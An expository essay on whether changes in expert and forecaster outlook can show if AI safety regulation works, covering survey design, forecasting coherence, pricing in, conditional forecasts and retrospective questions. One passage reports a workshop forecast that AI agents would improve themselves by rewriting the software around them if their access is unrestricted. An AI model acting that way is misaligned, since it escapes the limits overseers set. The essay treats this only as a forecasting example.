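# Judging AI safety regulation by changes in expert outlook, and how to measure those changes

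## What it means to judge regulation by a change in expert outlook

Governments have begun to pass laws, set up institutes and hold international summits to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. People sometimes judge whether these efforts are working by checking whether experts are more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI than they were a year earlier. A person's outlook here means a stated expectation about AI's effects or risks, such as that AI will do more good than harm or that it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. People who use this method give a law some of the credit if experts become more optimistic after it takes effect, and some of the blame if they become more pessimistic.

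Whether a change in outlook counts as good or bad depends on what the evaluator wants. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2022 and 2023 the share of officials who expected AI's long-run impact to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. An evaluator who wants officials to feel reassured would consider this a bad result, while one who wants them ready to act would consider it a good one. Neither could attribute the change to a comprehensive federal AI law, because Congress hadn't passed one, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have contributed.

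### Why people ask experts at all

Regulators can judge many regulations without asking experts. A road-safety agency can count crashes before and after it lowers a speed limit. The same approach works for some AI harms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and deepfakes are common enough to count. But 73% felt the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and a regulator that prevents an attack of that kind has no event to cite as evidence.

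Catastrophes like this may be rare, decades off, or unlike anything on record, so a year without one is very weak evidence about how likely they are. Surgeons face a similar problem when they have not yet seen a disastrous complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends estimating the highest risk still compatible with n complication-free operations, at 95% confidence, as about 3/n. This approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the risk that would leave a 5% chance of n clean results in a row. The approximation works for n above 30. If each year counts as one trial, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to lower the upper limit to 1% a year. For a single year the approximation fails, but solving the equation directly gives p = 0.95, so one quiet year excludes only annual risks above 95%.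 Even that overstates what a quiet year shows, because the calculation assumes a constant risk and AI systems keep changing.

A year without a catastrophe is also only weak evidence that a law worked. Suppose a law either halved the annual risk of catastrophe, from 2% to 1%, or did nothing. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99% if the law worked and 98% if it did nothing. After such a year, someone who began it 50% confident that the law worked should be about 50.3% confident.

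People who cannot wait 300 years turn to those who follow the field closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper for a monthly survey of AI forecasts, notes that policymakers "routinely consult experts". Governments have also long judged regulation by opinion. The OECD's *Measuring Regulatory Performance* (2012), a guide for officials, describes how member countries survey businesses and citizens to find out whether reforms are working. They do so partly because what firms think of the rules can influence where they invest and whether they comply.

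### Outputs, outcomes and outlook

Evaluators separate what a programme produces from what it achieves. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the audit office of the US Congress, defines outputs as the products or services a programme delivers, and outcomes as its desired results. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD scheme that starts with inputs, such as a budget, because a policy can be adopted but given few resources.

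A law might require AI developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which are documents setting out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reports and frameworks are the law's outputs, and the harm it prevents is its outcome. Outputs are easy to count but hard to interpret. Twice as many incident reports could mean that twice as many incidents occurred, or that companies reported a larger share of them.

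An expert's outlook is an opinion about outcomes. Experts form it partly from outputs, by reading the frameworks, and partly from everything else they know or feel about AI, so it can change independently of the outcomes themselves. The OECD reports that in many countries surveys showed negative perceptions of regulation while more factual measurements showed improvement. In Sweden, members of a business association ranked environmental law as the most burdensome area of regulation, but a measurement of administrative costs ranked company law first and environmental law eighth.

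The Swedish businesses may still be right, because administrative costs are mostly paperwork, and complying with an environmental rule can also mean buying new machinery. Sweden at least had two rankings to compare. No cost measurement exists to compare with opinions about an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so opinion could differ from reality for years without anyone noticing.

### Four kinds of optimism

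Reports about optimistic or pessimistic experts often merge four expectations:

- AI will be good for people on balance (benefit).
- A disaster on the scale of human extinction is unlikely (catastrophe).
- Advanced AI will come soon (timing).
- Governments will manage the risks and disruption competently (how well governments will cope).

A person can become more optimistic on one question and more pessimistic on another. Suppose that over a year, a researcher sees AI improve faster than she expected and her government open a competent testing institute. She now expects advanced AI in 15 years instead of 30, and she thinks better of governments. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 7% because the institute has less time to prepare, while her view of AI's overall benefit stays the same. A journalist could truthfully report that she has become more optimistic or more pessimistic,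 depending on which answer the report focused on.

Real survey answers also differ depending on which part of an expert's outlook the question measures. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of those respondents, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance experts, found that 36% expected AI's impact on society over two decades to be transformative, but only 18% expected its risks to be extreme.

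Timing is the oddest of the four, because it is unclear whether "soon" is a hopeful answer. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose something faster. An earlier date for HLMI is therefore good news to some of these researchers and bad news to others. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, which is evidence against reading shorter timelines as a sign of alarm.

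Expectations about how well governments will cope are the most closely related to a regulator's work. But they too can improve while fear of catastrophe grows, as they did for the imaginary researcher. An evaluator who asked her only about catastrophe would conclude that policy had failed that year.

### How a survey records a change

Each round of a repeated survey is called a wave. If the organisers draw a new sample for each wave, as Hatz and colleagues did, the design is a repeated cross-section. It can show that a group's answers changed, but not which people changed their minds. If the organisers survey the same people each time, the design is a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), as a three-year survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public.

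The advantage of a panel is visible in LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The organisers repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale whose highest level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. A repeated cross-section would have shown only a modest rise in the average. (A higher level on this scale means a bigger effect, whether good or bad, so the rise does not count as optimism of any of the four kinds.)

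The mean and the median can show different changes in the same group's outlook. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the answer of the person in the middle. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 50%. The mean is 14% and the median is 5%. If only the most worried expert changes their answer, from 50% to 25%, the mean falls to 9% and the median stays at 5%. Grace and colleagues found the same figures for extremely bad outcomes, with a mean of 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, and a median of 5% both times. The fall in their mean did not come only from a few extreme answers, since the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or higher also fell, from 48% to 38%. But because the median did not change, a report that quotes only the mean will give readers quite a different impression from one that quotes only the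 median.

Surveys also mix ratings with probabilities. A rating is a choice from an ordered scale, such as "somewhat positive", while a probability is a number for how likely an event is. In the same LEAP wave, 57.5% of experts rated AI's likely impact on the United States over the next 20 years as somewhat or very positive. That figure is the share of experts who chose those ratings, not the probability they assign to things going well. An expert's confidence in a good outcome could fall from 95% to 60% without changing their rating. Researchers can also check a probability once they know whether the event happened.

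### Whose outlook

The word "expert" covers several groups here. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk, nearly all of whom had worked on the subject for at least two years. It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and learn something about the group's views in between. Superforecasters are a third group, whom researchers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments and who may know little about AI when they start.

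In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). So if an organiser recruits more risk specialists for the second wave, the average outlook will become more pessimistic even if nobody has changed their mind.

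Policymakers' views should be measured separately from experts' views. Only 12 of the 272 Delphi participants gave a government as their employer, so a survey of experts is weak evidence of what officials think. Hatz and colleagues point out that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, and over half of the officials they surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A minister who says that governments will cope is also partly judging their own work. And because policymakers take advice from experts, an evaluator who pools the two groups may count one opinion twice.

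### The case for the test and the case against it

Evidence on whether AI is becoming safer is scattered across test results, company documents, incident reports and private conversations, and no official statistic combines it. Someone who works in the field can weigh all of it and give a number in minutes. Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in under three weeks. They argue that researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses about the technology because they are familiar with it, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are poor.

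Defenders of the test can add that experts need not be right about the level of risk. An expert who always estimates the danger at double its true size will still report a fall when the danger falls. Two survey waves can be compared as long as the errors stay roughly the same.

There are reasons to doubt experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that the wording of a question could double the answer. Researchers who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Progress can also outpace experts' expectations within weeks. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the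 survey had closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, reported a model at 3.1 hours. Expertise also brings no obvious advantage over general forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well. However, those questions concerned events only a few years away, and the outlooks that matter most to a safety law concern events that may be decades away or may never happen.

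The objection most relevant to regulation is that something other than the rules may have changed experts' outlook. The OECD lists trust in government, the state of the economy, media coverage and prior expectations among the influences on opinions of regulation, and warns that a change of government can shift those opinions even when the rules stay the same. Its respondents were businesses and citizens, and AI researchers may be less easily swayed. Still, several events in the fourteen months between the surveys of Grace and colleagues could each have changed researchers' minds. OpenAI released ChatGPT, two open letters about AI's dangers drew wide publicity, and governments around the world began to debate regulation.

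In other fields, an evaluator would deal with this by finding a comparison group of people the policy did not reach. AI safety regulation has no clean comparison group. Even AI researchers in countries without a safety law use the same models and read the same news as everyone else, and another country's law also affects them if it changes how a company builds a model it sells worldwide. It is still unclear how far better questions and survey designs can make up for this.

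## What a change in outlook can reveal about a regulation's effect

In November 2023, Ulrik Horn tried a small version of the test. The US president had just signed an executive order on AI, and the UK had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Horn checked whether the forecast risk had fallen in four questions about AI on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. In a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Horn reported no significant fall and thought the risk might even have risen. Horn had looked quickly, judging the last part of each graph by eye, and asked readers not to base big decisions on the result.

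Another user offered several reasons why the forecasts might not have improved even if the governments had helped. Forecasters might need more time to take in the news. The resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, might not capture the good news. New and more pessimistic forecasters might have joined. Or the forecasters might have expected governments to act all along, so their forecasts already reflected it. Horn, who had been wondering whether prediction markets could measure how much a new organisation reduces risk, had not considered that last possibility.

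If forecasters update slowly, a helpful policy can look useless. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* suggests checking for this by testing whether changes in a forecast correlate from day to day. If a fall today makes another fall tomorrow more likely, forecasters are still absorbing old news, and the evaluator should wait. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, their forecasts will overstate the effect of a vague declaration and understate the effect of a strong law.

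Forecasters may not be answering a question according to its resolution criteria, which can skew the forecast in either direction. The user who replied to Horn pointed to a Metaculus question about when someone would announce a weakly general AI. The forecast date had moved up to February 2026, even though two of the question's four criteria restricted training data in ways that ruled out the language models of 2023.

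### Why an expected law barely moves a forecast

Slow or careless forecasters can improve. Pricing in is harder to deal with, because it affects forecasters who make no mistakes at all.

Suppose a parliament is about to vote on an AI safety law. Forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 9% if the law passes and 14% if it fails, and they think it has an 80% chance of passing. Before the vote, their overall forecast has to combine the two cases:

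0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%

The forecast falls from 10% to 9% if the law passes and rises to 14% if it fails. The law lowers the risk by 5 points, but its passage lowers the forecast by only 1, because the forecasters had already counted on most of the benefit.

In general, if q is the probability that a law passes and d is the difference it makes to the risk, passage moves the forecast by (1 − q) × d. A law with the same effect would move the forecast by 2.5 points if it had an even chance of passing, but by only 0.05 points if forecasters were 99% sure of it. An evaluator who knows q can recover the true effect of 5 points by dividing the 1-point fall by 0.2, but this also multiplies by five any part of the change that had nothing to do with the law.

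Suppose that AI also improves faster than expected that year, which adds 3 points to the risk whether or not the law passes. The forecast rises from 10% to 12% over the year. Without the law it would have reached 17%, but someone who compares only the starting and final forecasts will conclude that the law failed. Correcting for pricing in makes the mistake worse, because dividing the 2-point rise by 0.2 suggests that the law added 10 points to the risk.

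Before the vote, the expected change is zero, because an 80% chance of a 1-point fall offsets a 20% chance of a 4-point rise. In any coherent forecast, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's (a sequence with this property is called a martingale). A forecaster who is at 10% today but expects to be at 8% on average next year already has reasons to think the risk is 8%, and should say so now.

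A change in outlook measures how far events differed from what people expected, not how much good a policy did. If everyone trusts a government to regulate well and it passes a good law, their outlook should not improve. The same law can improve people's outlook a lot if the government that passes it has a poor reputation.

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) points out that the rule against predictable drift requires only the average of the possible changes to be zero. The most likely change can still be a fall, as it was before the imaginary vote, if a less likely rise would be larger. Lewis gives the example of forecasts of whether something will happen before a fixed date, which usually fall as time runs out if they are rational. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one within ten years is 9.6%. After a year without a catastrophe, nine years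 remain and the chance is 8.6%. That fall is almost as large as the one caused by the imaginary law, but it happens without any government action. An evaluator can avoid this effect by asking in each wave about the same length of time, such as the next ten years.

### Testing whether forecasters change their minds too much

The same property lets researchers check whether forecasts are coherent without knowing what the right forecasts would have been. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed such a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021. The test is based on the idea that people who change their minds rationally should, on average, also become more certain.

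They imagine a woman called Abigail who puts the chance of a Republican victory at 35%, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. She has changed her mind a lot and ended up closer to 50% than she began. The test compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. Abigail's is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. Abigail's rose from about 0.23 to about 0.25.

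For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If p is today's forecast and p′ is tomorrow's, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). Since p′ equals p on average, the difference averages to zero. In the vote example, expected movement is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.04² = 0.0004. Uncertainty starts at 0.09 and averages 0.0896 after the vote, a fall of the same amount.

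Excess movement means forecasters changed their minds more than what they learned justified. Augenblick and Rabin show that this can happen when people overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. Too little movement can come from underreacting to news or clinging to an earlier view. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

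Excess movement also means that forecasts tended to drift towards 50%, so forecasts of a risk well below 50% tended to rise. If people who forecast AI catastrophes share this tendency, their estimates will gradually rise even if the danger stays the same, and a new law will look worse than it is.

The test cannot settle what happened in Horn's case. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single series of very small movements is never enough to show that a forecaster is irrational, so a flat line could come from slow forecasters or from rational ones who had learned nothing new. They recommend their main version of the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A 5-point change contributes 0.0025, so reaching that total would take 1,200 such changes. The test is therefore useful for studying how a platform's forecasters behave across many questions, but not for judging one law. It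 also does not work on forecasts of a date, such as the arrival of HLMI, unless the forecasters report how uncertain they are.

### What else changes experts' minds

Even coherent forecasts respond to everything their authors learn, and a law is rarely the biggest news of the year.

Faster AI progress usually makes a law look worse, as the 3 points of bad news did. The effect can be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow.

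Disappointing progress has the opposite effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial that tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work for reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with chatbots to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The organisers then asked 65 of the forecasters again about the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a biosecurity law had taken effect between the two surveys, someone comparing them would have credited the law with the decline.

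People will blame a new law for an AI accident that happens soon after it takes effect, and will credit it for a year without accidents. Either judgment is fair only if the law was supposed to prevent the kind of accident in question.

Publicity can bias the judgment of a regulation in either direction. A signing ceremony may reassure people about a law that does very little. Horn admitted that the enthusiasm behind the post had probably followed media coverage more than any real change in the risk. But a long public debate about a bill also spreads its supporters' warnings, which may make people more worried just as the law passes.

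If a law requires companies to report dangerous failures, experts will learn about failures that would otherwise have stayed secret. Their estimates of risk may then rise because the law is working as intended, which makes it look worse than it is. Experts who already suspected that companies were hiding failures will have allowed for them, and may be relieved to find fewer than they feared. But those who took the lack of reports as a sign of safety will become more pessimistic, and a law that kept the same failures secret would be judged more favorably.

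Alarm can also be the reason a law exists. In a 2023 workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked forecasters and specialists how likely the US was to restrict the computing power used to train AI by 2025. The median answer was 10%, but it rose to 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. To count as "moderate", the disaster had to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which is a fairly low bar. If such a catastrophe had an even chance of happening, someone who learned only that the restrictions existed should be 75% confident that it had come first.

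The direction of this bias depends on the comparison. If an evaluator compares countries, strict laws will look harmful because experts will be more pessimistic in the countries that were frightened enough to pass them. But if the evaluator follows one country over time, the first survey may take place when experts are most alarmed. Their outlook will improve as the shock wears off, and the evaluator will credit the law for the improvement.

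### Asking for the risk with and without a law

One way to separate a law's effect from that of other news is to compare how expert outlook changes on a risk the law targets and on one it does not. A more direct way is to ask experts for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, partly because decision-makers have made little use of forecasts that do not show how their decisions affect the outcome.

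In the vote example, an organiser would ask experts to estimate the risk if the law passes and the risk if it fails, then ask again at the end of the year.

| | Risk with the law | Risk without the law | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| After the law passes | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| After the bad news about AI | 12% | 17% | 12% |

Judging by the overall forecast, the law seems to have failed, but the gap between the two conditional forecasts stays at 5 points throughout. If experts later decide that the law is weaker than they thought, the gap will shrink. The gap is still an opinion, because nobody will ever see what the risk would have been without the law, but it reflects what experts think of the law rather than of everything that happened that year.

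Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used such questions to study real policies in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round safety rules, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

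If the dangerous capability and the safeguards arrived in the same year, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the safeguards would look like a failure in a before-and-after comparison. According to the experts' conditional answers, the safeguards would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, most of what the capability had added. This figure does not show how much of the reduction is due to the screening law, because the experts judged the measures together.

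A conditional forecast can also mislead by attributing to one policy the effects of others that would probably accompany it. In the Metaculus workshop, the median forecast was a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around them if models' access to their own programming interfaces was not restricted, and a 67% chance if it was. This 23-point difference may overstate the effect of the restrictions, because they would probably come with export controls on powerful models. Participants gave a 7% chance to the restrictions and a 5% chance to both policies together, so the export controls would exist in five out of seven cases where the restrictions did. With both in place, the median forecast of self-improvement was 60%. For these figures to be consistent, the chance with the restrictions alone would have to be about 84%, only about 6 points lower than without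 them. This calculation uses medians, and only five or six people answered the average question, so it should not be taken as an estimate of either policy's effect.

The workshop's figures on computing power suggest a similar problem in the other direction. If governments mostly pass a law after a disaster, forecasters who imagine the law will also imagine the disaster and give a higher risk estimate. Organisers can reduce both problems by asking forecasters to assume that everything is the same in both cases until the day of the vote, and that only the result differs.

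The question must also describe the policy clearly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They answered once assuming that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average estimate fell from about 22% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers. The expected severity of all 24 risks fell. But the organisers kept the description of the efforts brief and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The results suggest that these experts think policy can help, but a government could not use the results to choose or assess a particular law.

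Researchers can be more specific by writing out what a policy would change. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a language model writes scenarios of AI harm and then rewrites them as if certain policies were in force. Members of the public rate both versions for severity, number of people affected and plausibility, so everyone considers the same consequences. However, those consequences come from the language model, so a lower severity rating is weak evidence that the policy would work.

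### Whether people can answer hypothetical questions

People may be bad at predicting what they would think if something happened. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested this with two bags of blue and orange balls in different proportions. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated how likely it was that each bag had been chosen. One group saw the ball before answering. A second group answered before seeing it, assuming it was a particular colour. A third group also answered before seeing the ball, but gave an estimate for each colour on the same screen.

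People made errors more than 50% larger when they imagined one colour than when they saw the ball, mostly because they drew too weak a conclusion from the imagined colour. Answering for both colours removed the extra error only if blue and orange were equally informative. Most of the economists whom Aina and colleagues asked for predictions expected that considering both possibilities in advance would reduce bias or make no difference.

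If experts treat laws the way the participants treated the balls, they will understate the gap between the risk with a law and the risk without it, and so give the law too little credit. Asking them for both risks together may not fix this, because a law's passage and its failure are rarely equally informative. In the vote example, one moved the forecast by 1 point and the other by 4.

The comparison has limits, though. Aina and colleagues deliberately left out weak evidence, but news of a single law may be weak evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen, and Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence. The tasks also differ, because the participants reasoned backwards from a ball to the bag it came from, while an expert who assesses a law reasons forwards from the law to its effects.

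Some evidence suggests that professionals handle assumptions better. Economists routinely forecast growth or inflation by assuming a certain path for interest rates. *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) examined three well-known sets of US economic forecasts to see whether changes in the assumed interest rate carried through properly to the other figures. It found no strong evidence of systematic bias. But these forecasters regularly see interest rates change and find out what the economy did next, and nobody has had that kind of practice with laws against AI catastrophes.

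Organisers can give experts practice by asking about assumptions that will soon prove true or false. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how different results of the chatbot trial would affect the risk of an outbreak, then surveyed them again once the results were in. An organiser could do the same before a vote on a law and, if it passes, check whether experts who said they would lower their estimate by 2 points did so. This would test whether experts can predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are right.

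*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that a probability has no authority without the evidence behind it. This broader objection would apply even if experts handled hypotheticals perfectly. It also applies to conditional questions, because if 14% and 9% are both guesses, so is the 5-point difference. But the difference is easier to examine than either figure, because an expert who believes in it should be able to explain how the law produces it. Someone who expects DNA screening to prevent epidemics must believe that attackers would need to order synthetic DNA and that the companies selling it would notice. Biologists can investigate whether attackers would need synthetic DNA, and a regulator can place suspicious test orders to see how many the companies catch.

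## How questions are worded and answers scored

Suppose an AI researcher thought last year that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and now puts the chance at 6%. A survey organiser could try to detect this change in three ways:

- Ask a retrospective question, such as whether she is more or less worried than a year ago. She should answer "less".
- Ask her to rate the risk as low, moderate or high in both years, and compare the ratings. She may well choose "moderate" both times.
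- Ask her for a probability in both years. She should answer 10% and then 6%.

A retrospective question needs only one survey, so an evaluator can use it even if nobody ran a survey before a law passed. But it usually records only the direction of a change, which respondents have to judge from memory. With ratings and probabilities, the organiser calculates the change by comparing two waves of the survey.

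### Asking people how their views have changed

People are bad at noticing changes in their own views. In *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe two phone interviews with each of 163 Pennsylvania voters, in August and October 1996. The voters rated two presidential candidates, welfare reform and the importance of the environment from 0 to 100. On each topic, about half changed their rating by 10 points or more, but 75% to 89% said their position had not changed. Voters whose ratings had changed were not significantly more likely to report a change than those whose ratings had not.

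Some of these voters may have been right, because a person with a stable opinion of a candidate might still say 60 one month and 70 the next. Lowenthal and Loewenstein accept that such errors could explain part of the gap. The errors are less likely to explain a result from an earlier national study, in which about 22% of people named a different party allegiance in 1976 than in 1972, and 91% of those people said they had not changed.

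The psychologist Michael Ross has suggested that people work out what they used to think by starting from their present opinion and adjusting it according to how they think opinions usually change, rather than by retrieving the old opinion from memory. Most people think political opinions are stable, so they report too little change. But they can also report too much. Many people believe that everyone becomes more conservative with age, and in one study parents reported more change in their own views over a decade than their children reported in theirs, although the two groups had changed by similar amounts.

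Knowing that memory can be biased may not help much. *From Primary to Presidency*, a study of 602 US citizens during the 2016 election, found that people who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. Most rejected the possibility that their memory was biased. AI experts may do better if they have published their earlier estimates. However, an expert who keeps reading that the field is becoming more worried might wrongly conclude that their own worry has grown too.

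Retrospective questions also fail when people use them to express what they think now, which is called response substitution. In 2017, a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) that these voters probably meant they supported Moore anyway.

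Graham and Coppock tested the problem with Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician from Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When they asked people directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In an experiment, they also had about half of the participants, chosen at random, read about the accusation before all participants rated their support on a seven-point scale. Contrary to the direct answers, reading about the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' support but lowered Republicans' support by 2 points.

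An AI researcher who has been equally worried for ten years might answer "more worried" every year, just to express concern. If many researchers did this, the field would seem to grow more pessimistic even if no one had changed their mind.

Asking people for their current opinion first reduces the problem. Across several topics, it lowered the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. Graham and Coppock prefer to ask for the current opinion and then ask what the person would have answered without knowing about the event. In the Cornish case, this method gave a fall of about 0.5 points among Democrats and 1.1 among Republicans. The sizes were inaccurate, but the larger fall was in the right party. An evaluator could ask experts for their current estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, then ask what they would have estimated if a law had not passed. The difference would show how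 much experts believe the law changed their estimates, which may differ from its actual effect.

### How economists measure sentiment

Economists have tracked optimism for decades, mostly without asking people to recall their old opinions. Every month ZEW, a German research institute, asks financial analysts and investors what they expect from the economy over the next six months. Its indicator is a net balance, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, and ZEW calculates changes by subtracting one month's balance from another's. ZEW's *Economic Expectations Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) reports a balance of −10.2 in May 2026, from 188 participants, up 7 points from April. The balance for November was 35.6, according to trend.at's *ZEW-Konjunkturerwartungen steigen auf 35,6 Punkte* (2026).

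Analysts' expectations can rise even when they think the economy is doing badly. In May, their assessment of Germany's current situation fell by 4.1 points to −77.8 while their expectations rose. It is easier to expect an improvement when conditions are very bad. The same could happen in a survey that asked whether AI risk will rise or fall next year, where an expert who thinks the risk is enormous but slightly past its peak would count as an optimist.

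The University of Michigan's survey of US consumers interviews about 1,000 people a month, according to its *Survey Description*, and asks whether they are better or worse off financially than a year ago. This is easier to answer than a question about a past opinion, because people can check their pay and bills. Interviewers then ask "Why do you say so?", and the university's *Example of a Code Frame for an Open-Ended Question* includes codes for reasons such as a pay rise. An AI survey could similarly ask whether companies disclose more about their safety tests than a year ago, and why the respondent thinks so.

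The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* explains how the retrospective question is combined with four others, about people's future finances, business conditions over one year and five years, and whether now is a good time to buy household goods. Each question's score is its net balance plus 100. If the five scores are x₁ to x₅, the index is:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) / 6.7558 + 2.0

The divisor comes from the total in 1966, the base year, and the 2.0 corrects for changes to the sample design in the 1950s. If positive and negative answers were equally common on every question, the index would be 76. A 10-point rise in the balance on the retrospective question alone would raise the index by about 1.5 points.

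Asking people how they are doing now can give a different impression from asking the same people how their situation has changed. The FRED Blog (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes a survey in which 75% of US adults said they were doing at least okay financially in 2019 and 73% said so in 2025. But the share who said they were no worse off than a year earlier dropped sharply after the pandemic. Both can be true, because a household can lose income and still be okay.

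### Weaknesses of repeated ratings and probabilities

If a survey repeats a question over time, people don't have to remember their old opinions, but their answers may be unstable. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people do not have a settled opinion on most political issues, and answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. An AI researcher who has just read about a cyberattack might rate the risk higher than she would have a day earlier. Answers can also be too stable. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some people in a German panel remembered their answers from the previous wave. If people repeat an old answer to seem consistent, the survey will miss real changes.

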